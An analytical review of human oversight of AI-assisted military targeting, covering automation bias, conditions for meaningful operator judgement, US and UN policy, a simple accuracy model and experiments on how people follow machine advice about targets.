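Supporters of the first two views disagree about whether people or machines make better decisions about attacks. A third view is that a person's presence alone has little effect on the quality of those decisions. Operators may prevent many wrongful attacks if they can check targets and reject them, but if they can do neither, their approval is only a formality. People who hold this view disagree about how often armed forces can meet these conditions.

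### Why approval can become a formality

Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, argues that a human in the loop gives "a false sense of security". Kahn, an analyst at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thinks the main danger of military AI is how people use it, above all automation bias. Adding a human supervisor doesn't automatically make a machine safer, and can even make accidents more likely by giving another task to someone already under stress.

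Time pressure is one reason supervision can fail. If software proposes targets faster than people can check them, the approver must either hurry or delay the operation. Critics warned at a September hearing in Washington that AI targeting may outpace human verification (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Some approvals in recent wars reportedly took seconds, which is enough time to read a recommendation but not to investigate it.

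Opaque software weakens supervision further. Suppose a program gives a house a score of 92 out of 100 for being a command post, without showing why. The operator has no specific fact to check or dispute, so refusing means trusting a hunch over the score, while approving requires no reason. Experience then reinforces the habit of approving. After fifty recommendations that seemed fine, checking the next one carefully looks like wasted effort, and the operator may never learn whether the fifty were correct.

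Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, sees a more basic problem than haste. He argues that people at war have handed so much of their thinking to machines that the single soldier making a deliberate choice is becoming "an obsolete legal fiction". This seems too strong for the Kabul strike, where one commander had the authority to fire and used it. It fits Uruzgan better, because those who knew about the children there did not make the decision to attack.

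If the sceptics are right that human approval is usually meaningless, there are still several possible responses: ban the weapons, let them operate without it, or try to make approval meaningful. Castellanos-Jankiewicz wants a binding treaty, and Kahn favours the last option.

### The reply: training, testing and design

Kahn argues for repairing human supervision because armed forces have far more control over their users than a software company does. They can decide who operates a system, test it with those people, write the procedures and make everyone practise. They also have decades of experience with highly automated equipment in stressful settings.

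Kahn doesn't want manual control everywhere, and gives the example of the F/A-18, a US Navy jet. When a catapult launches it from a carrier, the flight computer sets the angle of climb, and pilots keep their hands off the stick because correcting by hand makes a crash more likely. The flight manual tells them to try to "remain out of the loop" while watching closely. Human input can therefore do harm, and a rule that always requires it is a bad one. But the example applies poorly to targeting, because the Navy knows exactly what a good launch looks like and can measure every one. A targeting system faces an enemy who is trying to deceive it, and often nobody establishes afterwards whether it was right.

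Experiments can test how much training and on-screen explanations help, but whether armed forces will pay for them is a separate worry. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the Pentagon office that has overseen responsible use of AI since 2022. By February 2026, the Pentagon office had filled three of its ten posts, according to Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*. Other offices also test weapons, so the vacancies don't mean that testing has stopped, but they are a poor sign for a reply that depends on institutions doing careful work.

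Some advocates of autonomy, like people who are wary of it, call for testing. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, urges the United States to adopt autonomous systems faster. It also recommends that soldiers train with the software from the start, and that the force analyse after missions how the software behaved and where it failed.

### Five conditions for a real judgement

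"Train people better" is too vague to check. Five more specific conditions address the ways in which approval goes wrong.

*Enough time* means enough to check evidence other than the machine's recommendation. Reading a vehicle's markings may take a minute, and finding out who lives in a house may take days. Workload matters as well as the deadline, because an operator with a ten-minute deadline on each of six waiting targets can't spend ten minutes on each. For fixed targets this is mostly a staffing problem. If software proposes 100 buildings a day and each needs ten minutes, the checks take nearly 17 hours, or roughly two people on eight-hour shifts. Extra staff won't help with an incoming missile, because the enemy sets the deadline.

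*Independent information* comes from a source that is unlikely to share the machine's error. Suppose software identifies a man as a commander because he carries the commander's phone. If the commander has given the phone to a cousin, an operator who checks where the phone has been will still agree with the software, but someone who sees the man's face might not. Independence is a matter of degree, as the matching reports from Ramos's snipers and machine-gunners showed. Engineers want to feed the software every available source, but once they add a source, the operator can no longer use it as a separate check.

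One condition is that the operator *records a judgement before seeing the machine's advice*. A man with a long object over his shoulder looks more like a gunman once the screen has labelled him "armed". If the operator has already written down an opinion, the label can't shape it, and a second person can see any disagreement and look again. The opinion needs to be written down because people can revise an unrecorded one without noticing. But the machine's alert is often the only reason anyone is looking at the man. A force could mix flagged scenes with unflagged ones and hide which is which, but then people would have to watch much more video.

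*Known error rates* help the operator judge when to doubt the system. A single overall figure is not much use for this. A system might be right 95% of the time overall, but 99% of the time for tanks and 70% for armed men at dusk. An operator who knows only the overall figure will trust the system far too much when it identifies armed men at dusk. The rates have to come from conditions like those of the mission, and they go out of date when the enemy changes tactics. They also have to cover targets the system misses, because an operator who hears only about false alarms may take an empty screen as proof that an area is clear. To keep the rates accurate, a force has to investigate what it actually hit.

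*Authority to refuse without penalty* matters because doubt is useless if the operator is afraid to act on it. If a refusal needs a written justification and an approval doesn't, or if a superior counts strikes per shift, approving is safer for the operator's career. Mistaken refusals are also more visible. Everyone will hear about it if a man the operator spared later kills soldiers, but nobody may ever identify a civilian who died in an approved strike. A force can correct for this by treating silence as a refusal and requiring the same paperwork for either decision. It would still have to review refusals, since an operator who rejects everything leaves real attackers free. The aim is to penalize the operator no more for a reasonable refusal that turns out badly than for a reasonable approval that does.

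The conditions depend on one another. An operator who knows that the software is wrong about three in ten armed men at dusk, but has no other information, can't tell which men it is wrong about. If operators get extra time but no other source, they can only look longer at the same picture, which is roughly what happened in Kabul.

The conditional view differs here from Noel Sharkey's. Sharkey rejects having a person merely approve a target that software has selected, but on the conditional view this could be good enough if all five conditions held. Free human deliberation, which Sharkey ranks highest, could still fail if everything the person knew came from one bad tip.

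A sceptic can answer that these conditions remove the speed that armed forces bought the software for, so commanders will drop them as soon as a war gets difficult. This prediction about institutions could be true even if people can judge well under the right conditions, and only the record of actual wars can test it.

### Control before the attack

Sometimes nobody can judge an individual shot, because it comes too fast or the weapon is out of radio contact. Human control then consists of what people decided before launch, mainly where the weapon may attack, for how long and against what.

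A limit on area helps because a commander can find out who is in a small place. In trenches that civilians left months ago, misidentifying a target does less harm because almost everyone there is a combatant. A limit on duration helps because the commander's information becomes outdated; a road that is empty at dawn may have a bus on it at eight. A limit on target type works best with objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars, because their status depends less on facts that a sensor can't detect. A strict limit of one kind can make up for a loose limit of another. A weapon that hunts warships for hours on the open sea may well endanger fewer civilians than one that attacks any vehicle in a town for ten minutes.

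Castellanos-Jankiewicz describes a case from about two years ago in which a swarm of ten Ukrainian drones attacked a field near Bakhmut and killed at least two soldiers. AI identified the targets. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who makes the drones, said of the chosen area, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." Civilians' safety therefore depended mostly on the choice of field. Nothing in Kokhanovskyy's description suggests that the drones would have spared a farmer who walked into it.

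The Russian attack on Zaporizhzhia in July is an example of a bad limit on target type. Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that the drones' operators "selected a target category, not a victim". He concludes that control before launch leaves the accountability gap open, because nobody can verify afterwards what a jammed drone detected. That is a serious problem for punishing such attacks, but less so for preventing them. A rule against sending such drones after fuel tanks in a city would have kept them away from the petrol station, even if no court could ever try anyone.

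The officer who sets the limits usually has more time than an operator but needs most of the same things, including information about local civilians from a source other than the targeting software, error rates for the type of terrain involved, and the freedom to report that the weapon is unsuitable. However, the officer can't react if conditions change after launch. Keeping the time after launch short reduces the risk of such a change but doesn't remove it.

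### What the US directive requires

The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains that the US government treats "appropriate" as a flexible term, with no single level of judgment that suits every situation. People can exercise this judgment when they plan an attack, so the phrase doesn't require a human in the loop.

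The directive is most specific about control before the attack. Testing must give confidence that a weapon will finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or request further instructions. The directive also calls for training, realistic tests against an enemy who adapts, and controls that a trained operator can readily understand and use to switch the weapon off. Most new autonomous weapons need senior officials' approval before development and again before use.

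The directive leaves much of the list of five conditions open. It sets no minimum time for a decision, and it doesn't require a second source of information or a judgement recorded in advance. The tests should produce error rates, but the directive doesn't require that operators see them. It also doesn't protect an operator who refuses because of a doubt. US soldiers must refuse clearly unlawful orders, but that duty doesn't help much when an operator can't tell whether a blurred figure is carrying a rifle or a rake.

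Another gap, according to CSIS, is that people still apply the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon to the drone or missile and not to the software that picks targets and directs the drones. CSIS would extend the definition to software that can do this without a person. The broader definition may still not cover a program that only recommends targets to a person who approves them in seconds, the arrangement that worries sceptics most.

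On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, in the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026). In the order, he criticizes "undue bureaucracy" under earlier administrations and doesn't specify how much human judgement an attack needs. The order requires AI systems to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor and correct what they do. It also calls for standard testing methods and a curriculum on what AI can and can't do, both of which could help operators learn how often their systems fail.

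A week later Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defence secretary about the risks of a rapid update, asking how the department would limit the harm if the new version shortened testing or reduced the room for human judgement (Gallego, 2026). The Senate Armed Services Committee meanwhile put the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" into its draft defence bill for 2027, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. If Congress passed the bill, the Pentagon could no longer drop the standard on its own, but the wording would be as flexible as before.

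The 90-day deadline passed in early September, and it is unclear whether the department met it. That same week, *Trump's AI mandate*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, argued for building human control into the systems instead of relying on a better definition.

Details such as shift length and the order in which a screen shows information probably belong in unit procedures. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development website, compares the policies of Australia's allies and offers five draft procedures for units, because formal doctrine does not yet include them.

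### The UN talks and the Geneva conference

In 2023, the UN expert group under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member countries, adopted a report by consensus. The group recommended that governments limit a weapon's targets, duration, area and scale of operation "when necessary", and that they train its operators. Each government decides when the limits are necessary.

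Kahn notes that the group's later working draft, known as the rolling text, refers to automation bias. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, a non-binding statement that the United States launched in 2023, also refers to it and recommends training people to understand a system's limits. These references are progress, but they don't commit anyone to a particular remedy. A government could respond with a one-hour briefing or by redesigning how its operators see and judge targets, and only the redesign would come close to meeting the five conditions. Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that the group's 2026 report covers human control both before and during use, but objects that it gives no responsibility to the companies that build the systems.

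| Condition | US directive (2023) | UN expert group's report (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Enough time | No minimum | Left open |
| Independent information | Left open | Left open |
| Judgement recorded first | Left open | Left open |
| Known error rates | Testing and training required, but not disclosure of rates to operators | Training recommended |
| Refusal without penalty | Left open | Left open |
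| Limits on area and duration | Required, as the commander intends | Recommended "when necessary" |
| Limits on target type | No general limit, but senior review of most autonomous weapons | Recommended "when necessary" |

The treaty's review conference in Geneva in November 2026 could have started negotiations on binding rules. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed this, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for it. Governments extended the discussions for two years instead. ABC News reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but conceded that the glass might be half empty. Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate".

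Accounts differ on who was responsible for the conference's failure to agree on a treaty mandate. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to US and Russian opposition, while Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, names only Russia as having blocked formal negotiations. The convention takes decisions by consensus, so one objection is enough to block a proposal, and the same rule will apply to any text the talks produce by 2028.

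## When a human check makes targeting more accurate

The five conditions describe what an operator needs, but not how good the operator's judgement has to be. That depends on how good the machine is, and three numbers are enough to calculate it.

### The break-even point

Suppose software labels each object it detects as a lawful target or not, and an operator then accepts or reverses the label. Let p be the machine's accuracy, meaning the share of its labels that are right. Let c be the chance that the operator corrects a wrong label, and s the chance that the operator overturns a right one. The final decision is right if the machine was right and the operator left the label alone, or if the machine was wrong and the operator corrected it:

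joint accuracy = p(1 − s) + (1 − p)c

Without the operator, accuracy would be p. The check raises accuracy by (1 − p)c, the share of decisions in which the operator corrects an error, and lowers it by ps, the share in which the operator introduces one. It therefore helps only if (1 − p)c is greater than ps.

If a machine is right 90% of the time, and an operator corrects half of its errors but overturns 5% of its correct labels, their joint accuracy is 90.5%, slightly better than the machine alone. If the operator overturns 10% of the correct labels, joint accuracy is 86%, and the force would have been more accurate without the check. These values, like the others about targets below, are illustrations and not measurements.

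If engineers improve the machine to 98% accuracy and the operator still corrects half of its errors (c = 0.5) and overturns 5% of its right labels (s = 0.05), joint accuracy rises to 94.1%, which is lower than the machine's accuracy alone. The operator helped the weaker machine but now lowers accuracy, because there are fewer errors to correct and more right labels to wrongly overturn. To break even, c has to be nine times as large as s with the first machine and 49 times as large with the second.

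Telling operators to be more suspicious doesn't achieve this, because suspicion tends to raise both c and s. An operator who reversed one label in five at random would lower the accuracy of any machine that is right more than half the time. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people check AI's work, warns that a test which counts only the errors people catch rewards suspicion. A force would also reward suspicion if it graded its operators only on planted errors.

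An operator may also catch a smaller share of errors as the machine improves, because errors become rarer and people are bad at finding rare things. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained observers can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in a tenth of images or fewer. One team tried seven remedies and found that only mixing in bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, but this also produced more false alarms.

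Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, found something similar with machine errors. People searched for a T among similar shapes, while simulated software drew a box around the shape it identified as the T. Sometimes the box was around the wrong shape and there was no T, so people could see the error by looking inside the box. They nearly always noticed these errors when the software was right half the time, but significantly less often when it was right 95% of the time. A second experiment, with accuracies from 70% to 90%, found only a weak trend in the same direction, so the problem may be serious only with very accurate machines.

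Even an ideal operator would have little influence on whether a weapon fires if the machine is much better at identifying targets. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, modelled a weapon whose operator is perfectly rational, knows the machine's abilities and has a separate source of information. They measured the share of uncertainty about whether the weapon fires that remains once the machine's classification is known. This share falls below 20% when the machine is more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects. The ideal operator wouldn't make decisions worse, since a rational person can always choose to follow the machine, but real operators can because they don't know exactly when to defer. A small influence can still be valuable, since an operator who changes one decision in fifty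 may be stopping the worst of the proposed attacks.

### Wrongful attacks and missed targets

Accuracy counts every error equally, although killing a family by mistake is usually much worse than letting a truck go. The errors an operator can introduce also depend on what the operator is allowed to do. If the operator can only veto attacks from a fixed list proposed by software, the only errors they can introduce are missed targets, by vetoing lawful attacks.

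For 1,000 proposals, the three examples above come out as follows:

| Machine's accuracy | Right proposals vetoed | Joint accuracy | Wrongful attacks prevented | Lawful targets missed | Targets missed per wrongful attack prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 0.905 | 50 | 45 | 0.9 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.86 | 50 | 90 | 1.8 |
| 98% | 5% | 0.941 | 10 | 49 | 4.9 |

In the second row, the check lowers accuracy but is still worth having if a wrongful attack is more than 1.8 times as bad as a missed target. That ratio is easy to accept when the target is a suspected fighter asleep at home, because the force can look for the suspect again tomorrow. It is harder to accept when the target may be a bomber approaching a crowded gate, because a miss could kill more civilians than a mistaken strike. The same operator using the same software may therefore be valuable on one mission and harmful on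 another.

The law doesn't specify how much military disadvantage commanders must accept to spare civilians. Wolf (2025) argues in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* that the duty to do everything "feasible" to verify a target lets commanders weigh the civilians a precaution would spare against its military drawbacks. Those drawbacks include the time reviewers spend and the lawful targets they wrongly reject.

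A veto's protection also has limits. In Douer and Meyer's model, the operator may attack objects that the machine has classified as non-targets, which can add wrongful attacks. Commanders may use the software more freely, and so lengthen the list, once they know that someone will review its output. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) had 292 people predict students' maths scores with advice from either an algorithm or another person. People chose the algorithm 66% of the time when they had to accept the advice unchanged, and seven percentage points more often when they could adjust it. They were also less likely to correct advice that was badly wrong than advice that was slightly off. Predicting exam results is very different from choosing targets, but if a check catches half the errors on a list and leads a commander to double the list, the number of wrongful attacks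 stays the same.

### When targets are rare

Targeting software's advertised accuracy can be much higher than the accuracy of the list it gives the operator. In a hypothetical district of 1,000 people, 20 of them fighters, software that classifies 95% of each group correctly would flag 19 fighters. It would also flag 5% of the 980 civilians, which is 49 people, so most of the 68 people on the list would be civilians.

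The software is 95% accurate across the district, but only 28% of the people on its list are fighters. Software that flagged nobody would be 98% accurate. The current software would have to classify 99.9% of civilians correctly to flag only about one alongside the 19 fighters. Medical laboratories have the same problem with software that looks for rare sample-handling mistakes. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment* (2026) therefore recommends reporting what share of alerts are true and how much work it takes to review them.

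With so many errors on the list, almost any competent check will help. An operator who vetoed half of the civilians and a tenth of the fighters would spare about 25 civilians and miss about two more fighters. But about 25 civilians and 17 fighters would remain on the list, so most of the attacks would still be wrongful. To reduce civilians to a tenth of those attacked, the operator would have to veto 47 of the 49 civilians and no fighters.

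Independent information would help operators catch errors, but any one fact reveals only some of them. According to reports that Wolf discusses, operators in Gaza confirmed that a proposed target was male. This check would remove women flagged by mistake but not men flagged by mistake. If ten of the 49 civilians in the example were women, checking sex perfectly would still leave 39 civilians on the list.

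### When proposals multiply

Suppose a team receives 100 proposals, of which 10% are wrong, and catches half of the errors, so five wrongful attacks get through. Then the software starts producing 1,000 proposals, and the same team, with a tenth of the time for each, catches only a fifth of the errors, so 80 get through. If the team had still caught half, 50 would have got through. The extra volume therefore accounts for 45 of the 75 additional wrongful attacks, and hurried checking for the other 30.

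Better software may not make up for this. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of an agency that reviews applications. If AI triples the number of applications while better screening halves the error rate, harmful approvals rise by half. In the targeting example, halving the software's errors to 5% and keeping the careful team would still leave 25 wrongful attacks instead of five.

A commander could reply that the longer list also contains 900 lawful targets instead of 90, and that the share of attacks that are wrongful matters more than the number of wrongful attacks. This is fair if the force would otherwise have attacked the same number of targets with less care, or if hitting them sooner shortens the war. It is much weaker if the software leads to attacks that the force would never have made otherwise.

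### What studies of people and AI find

Researchers have compared people, machines and the two together on many tasks, most of them non-military. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as an operator does with a proposed target.

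The result depended heavily on who was better at the task. When people alone did better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the AI alone did better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. Both patterns appeared in one of the experiments. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and the two together 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI alone was also right 73% of the time, but people alone reached 81% and the two together 90%. The AI was wrong about 27% of the birds, so people must have corrected at least 63% of its errors to raise accuracy by 17 points. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves.

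The pattern has held with newer AI. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), AI agents searched for and analysed experiments involving generative AI, producing 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI again beat people alone, by 0.53, and again did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35, though only 171 comparisons included AI working alone. The researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work. Still, the two reviews share almost no studies, which makes their agreement more convincing.

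*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) provides data for calculating c and s in real decisions. In seven clinical studies, doctors made a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision. In three of the studies, their final decisions were more accurate than both the AI's answers and their own first diagnoses. With knee scans, the AI was right 80% of the time. The doctors corrected 66% of its errors but overturned 20% of its right answers, and accuracy fell to 77%. With videos of the bowel, the AI was right 73% of the time. The doctors corrected only 42% of its errors, but accuracy rose to 80% because they overturned just 5.5% of its right answers.

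The losses are not inevitable. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the 2024 review found no overall gain or loss among studies from 2022–23. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of over 40,000 diagnoses in which mixed groups of people and AI models did best, because the people and the models made different errors. This supports the demand for independent information, although pooling several opinions differs from giving one person a veto.

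The right comparison depends on the decision a force has to make. If an army is deciding whether to give its analysts software, it should compare people using AI with people working without it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 reports, found that about 86% had positive results on that comparison. To decide whether to let a weapon fire by itself, an army should compare the supervised weapon with the machine alone, and there the evidence for adding a person is much weaker. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* discusses earlier experiments on face matching, a task close to identifying a wanted person, in which people with AI advice never surpassed the AI.

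These studies mostly measure overall performance, so they can't settle whether a human check prevents wrongful attacks. A person and machine together could score below the machine alone and still make fewer of the errors that kill civilians. The experiments also rarely include an enemy trying to fool the software, the situation in which supporters of human control expect people to be most useful. *Confirmation bias* mentions a 2021 study that tested people and AI on cases unlike those the AI had trained on. Together they did no better than the AI alone on any of three tasks, but a result from 2021 is weak evidence about today's AI.

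Feedback may make people better at checking. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* re-examined the papers in the 2024 review and found that most had never told participants whether their decisions were right. When people received both feedback and explanations from the AI, the human–AI combination tended to outperform either one alone. When they received explanations without feedback, it tended to do worse than the better of the two. The finding is tentative, but it suggests that operators who never learn whom their strikes killed may not get better at checking.

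The 2026 review also found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task. It cautions that this doesn't establish cause, but simple arithmetic gives a reason to expect the pattern. Suppose the software from the earlier example, which is right about 99% of tanks but only 70% of armed men at dusk, has an operator who corrects half of its errors and overturns a tenth of its right labels. Reviewing the tanks would lower accuracy from 99% to about 90%, while reviewing the armed men would raise it from 70% to 78%. A force that knew these rates could assign the operator only to the armed men, but then no one would check the old tank in the playground.

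## Experiments on how people use machine advice about targets

Whether a human check makes targeting more accurate depends on how often operators correct the machine's errors and how often they overrule its correct answers. Most measurements of this come from civilian work such as reading medical scans, but five studies have asked people to judge simulated targets with a machine's advice. Their results appear to conflict. Students gave up their own answers more than half the time when a robot's random advice contradicted them, whereas Israeli military personnel trusted software less than they trusted human officers. Much of the apparent conflict comes from differences in what people could see for themselves and what each percentage counts.

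### Advice that people could not check

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) put people in the role of a drone operator. In each of 12 rounds, the participant saw eight aerial pictures of buildings for 650 milliseconds each. Four carried a symbol for enemies and four a symbol for civilian allies. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had carried. The participant answered and rated their confidence, and then a robot gave its opinion. The participant answered again and then decided whether to fire a missile.

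The robot told participants that it could process such images but might be wrong, and that the decision was theirs. In fact its advice was random, agreeing with them in half the rounds. To make people take the task seriously, the researchers showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the destruction after a drone strike. They also told participants that any enemies they spared would go on to kill civilians, so refusing to fire was not a safe choice.

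In the laboratory, 135 students reversed their identification in 58.3% of the rounds in which the robot disagreed. Their first answers were right 72.1% of the time, but accuracy fell to 53.8% when the robot disagreed. In an online version, 423 American adults reversed their identification 67.3% of the time when the robot disagreed, and their accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

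The lower accuracy figures cover only the rounds in which the robot disagreed with people's first answer. In the other rounds people almost always kept that answer, so their accuracy can hardly have changed. Over all rounds, the advice therefore lowered accuracy by roughly nine percentage points in the laboratory and twelve online, which is still a large drop for advice that contained no information.

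The robot's agreement was also harmful, because it raised participants' confidence even though it was random and so no evidence that they were right. Those who kept their answer after the robot agreed became more confident by about 16 points on a 100-point scale. An operator whose software happens to repeat their mistake will feel surer of it and have less reason to look again.

Given what the participants knew, many of their reversals were reasonable. In the laboratory, those who changed their answer had rated their confidence at about 49 out of 100, compared with 66 for those who kept theirs. The online participants also rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. Someone who is unsure and thinks a partner is more capable should often change their mind. The participants' mistake was believing that the robot was capable, and nothing in the experiment could correct that belief,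 because the researchers never told them who had been right and the picture left on the screen no longer contained the evidence.

The robot's appearance made little difference. A life-sized robot in the room was no more persuasive than a projection of it. Online, people reversed their decisions 67.9% of the time for an expressive humanoid and 65.1% for a plain machine that displayed its verdict as text. Holbrook and colleagues didn't include a human adviser, so people might have deferred just as often to a confident stranger. The results are therefore good evidence that people defer too much to an unproven machine, but much weaker evidence that its being a machine is the reason.

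In both versions, participants were less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that bad advice may therefore lead real operators to withhold a strike more easily than to launch one. That would mean fewer wrongful attacks and more missed targets. The pattern may not hold for soldiers like those in Kunar, who had been attacked every day for a week and had far more reason to see enemies than students who had just looked at pictures of children.

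### Aircraft that people could identify for themselves

In the next experiment, the evidence stayed on the screen. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries in 2022. Participants used the taper of an aircraft's wings, the shape of its wing tips and the shape of its tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country or an adversary. They practised on five aircraft without a time limit and learned at once whether they were right. Then they did ten rounds, with seven or ten seconds for each. The last five rounds were harder, and in the most difficult of them one of the three features was completely hidden.

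After giving a first answer, the participant usually received a recommendation from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and randomly varied whether the recommendation was right. The participant could then keep the first answer or switch. Because people and algorithms gave the same kind of advice, this design can distinguish deference to machines from deference to any adviser.

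In the full sample, people were especially likely to switch when the researchers described the adviser as well tested. Horowitz and Kahn also found that reliance on AI depended on how much people knew about it. Those with the least experience leaned slightly towards distrust, those with a little more relied on it too much, and the over-reliance levelled off among those with the most. This pattern resembles the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate their own competence. The most experienced group doesn't represent experts, though, because only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

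Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who had attended university and were aged 25 or under. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the AI's advice by comparing the aircraft with a guide, the cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of trials and the civilians in 9.0%.

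### What the West Point percentages count

The 3.9% is 20 of 516 trials, and the 9.0% is 143 of 1,592. Those totals seem to include every easier round with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong. Each of the 236 cadets did five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions involved AI, which would give about 524 such trials. About half of the trials could therefore never have counted as automation bias, because the advice in them was right.

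A second analysis by Kahn and colleagues includes only rounds in which the AI was wrong and adjusts for sex, age, practice scores, attitudes to AI and experience with it. It estimates that cadets followed the wrong advice 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%. These figures are about twice as high as those in the first analysis, mainly because they leave out the rounds with right advice. They are the relevant figures for a commander who needs to know what happens when software makes a mistake, but they are probably still too low for that purpose. When the AI's wrong answer matched a participant's own, the participant had no answer to switch, but the trial still counted as one in which they hadn't followed the AI.

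A more serious problem is that Kahn and colleagues count as algorithm aversion every trial in which the AI was right and the participant didn't switch answers. A cadet who correctly answered "enemy", got the same answer from the AI and kept it would count as averse. They report aversion in 44.4% of trials for cadets and 45.1% for civilians, and conclude that people were more likely to discount good advice than to accept bad advice.

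Most of the supposed aversion probably consists of cases in which the AI agreed with a cadet's correct first answer. If the AI was right in half of the 516 trials, or about 258, then the cadets kept their first answer in 229 of those, which is 89% of them and 44.4% of all trials. They had identified 77% of the aircraft correctly during practice. At that accuracy, correct advice would have contradicted a wrong first answer only about 60 times, and the cadets would have kept their answer in about half of those cases. This estimate is rough, because their accuracy under time pressure may have been different. Still, it means that the 44.4% can't be read as the share of good advice that cadets rejected. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that the measure can't fully separate distrust of the AI from confidence in a first answer.

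The finding about wrong advice holds despite this criticism, since a participant who switched from a right answer to a wrong one clearly followed the AI. But the criticism undermines the claim that cadets and civilians are equally averse, because that claim compares two numbers that depend heavily on how often each group was initially right.

### Whether training explains the cadets' result

Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' education may have made them better at judging when to trust AI. West Point teaches all cadets about military technology and how to work with AI, and the cadets in the study knew more about AI than the civilians. They were enthusiastic about its uses but doubted its accuracy more than the civilians did. Among civilians, those who thought AI more accurate than people outnumbered those who disagreed by 27 percentage points, while among cadets, those who disagreed outnumbered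 those who agreed by 7 points.

The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as well tested, while it made little difference to them whether the adviser was a person or an algorithm. The young civilians hardly responded to either piece of information. Responding to the description did not help the cadets in the experiment, because the "well tested" adviser was wrong just as often as the other one. But their response to a single sentence about testing suggests that operators might well use honest error rates if an armed force provided them.

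It is much less clear whether training caused any of this. West Point selects its students, and only 45% of the invited cadets completed the survey. The cadets were also far better at the task than the civilians, who identified 52% of the practice aircraft correctly. That is hardly better than guessing between two options, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The gap remains after adjusting for practice scores, but five practice aircraft are a crude measure of skill.

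The groups differed in other ways too. The civilians came from nine countries and answered in 2022, before ChatGPT made AI a daily tool for many people, while the cadets answered in 2025. Kahn and colleagues argue that the average person's understanding of AI has probably not changed enough to matter, but they offer little direct evidence for this.

In the analysis that adjusts for whether participants were cadets, their experience with AI doesn't predict whether they followed wrong advice. So if West Point's education did help, general familiarity with AI was probably not the reason. Practice in making consequential decisions might have helped, or the habit of checking an aircraft against a guide before calling it hostile, but the experiment can't distinguish these effects from selection into West Point.

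The 9,000-person survey suggests that people with a little knowledge of AI rely on it the most. If so, a one-hour briefing could make a wary operator overconfident in the software. This is speculative, since the survey compared different people and didn't follow anyone through a course. A trial could test it by randomly assigning operators to different kinds of training and counting both the bad advice they accept and the good advice they reject. Neither aircraft study trained anyone in how to use AI advice, so for now the evidence that training works is mostly a comparison between trainee officers and people who never applied to become officers.

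### Strikes that people had to approve

Identifying an aircraft is only part of a decision to attack. Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky studied the decision itself in *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution in July. They built a close replica of an AI decision-support system in military use. They then ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract, which the security writer Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*.

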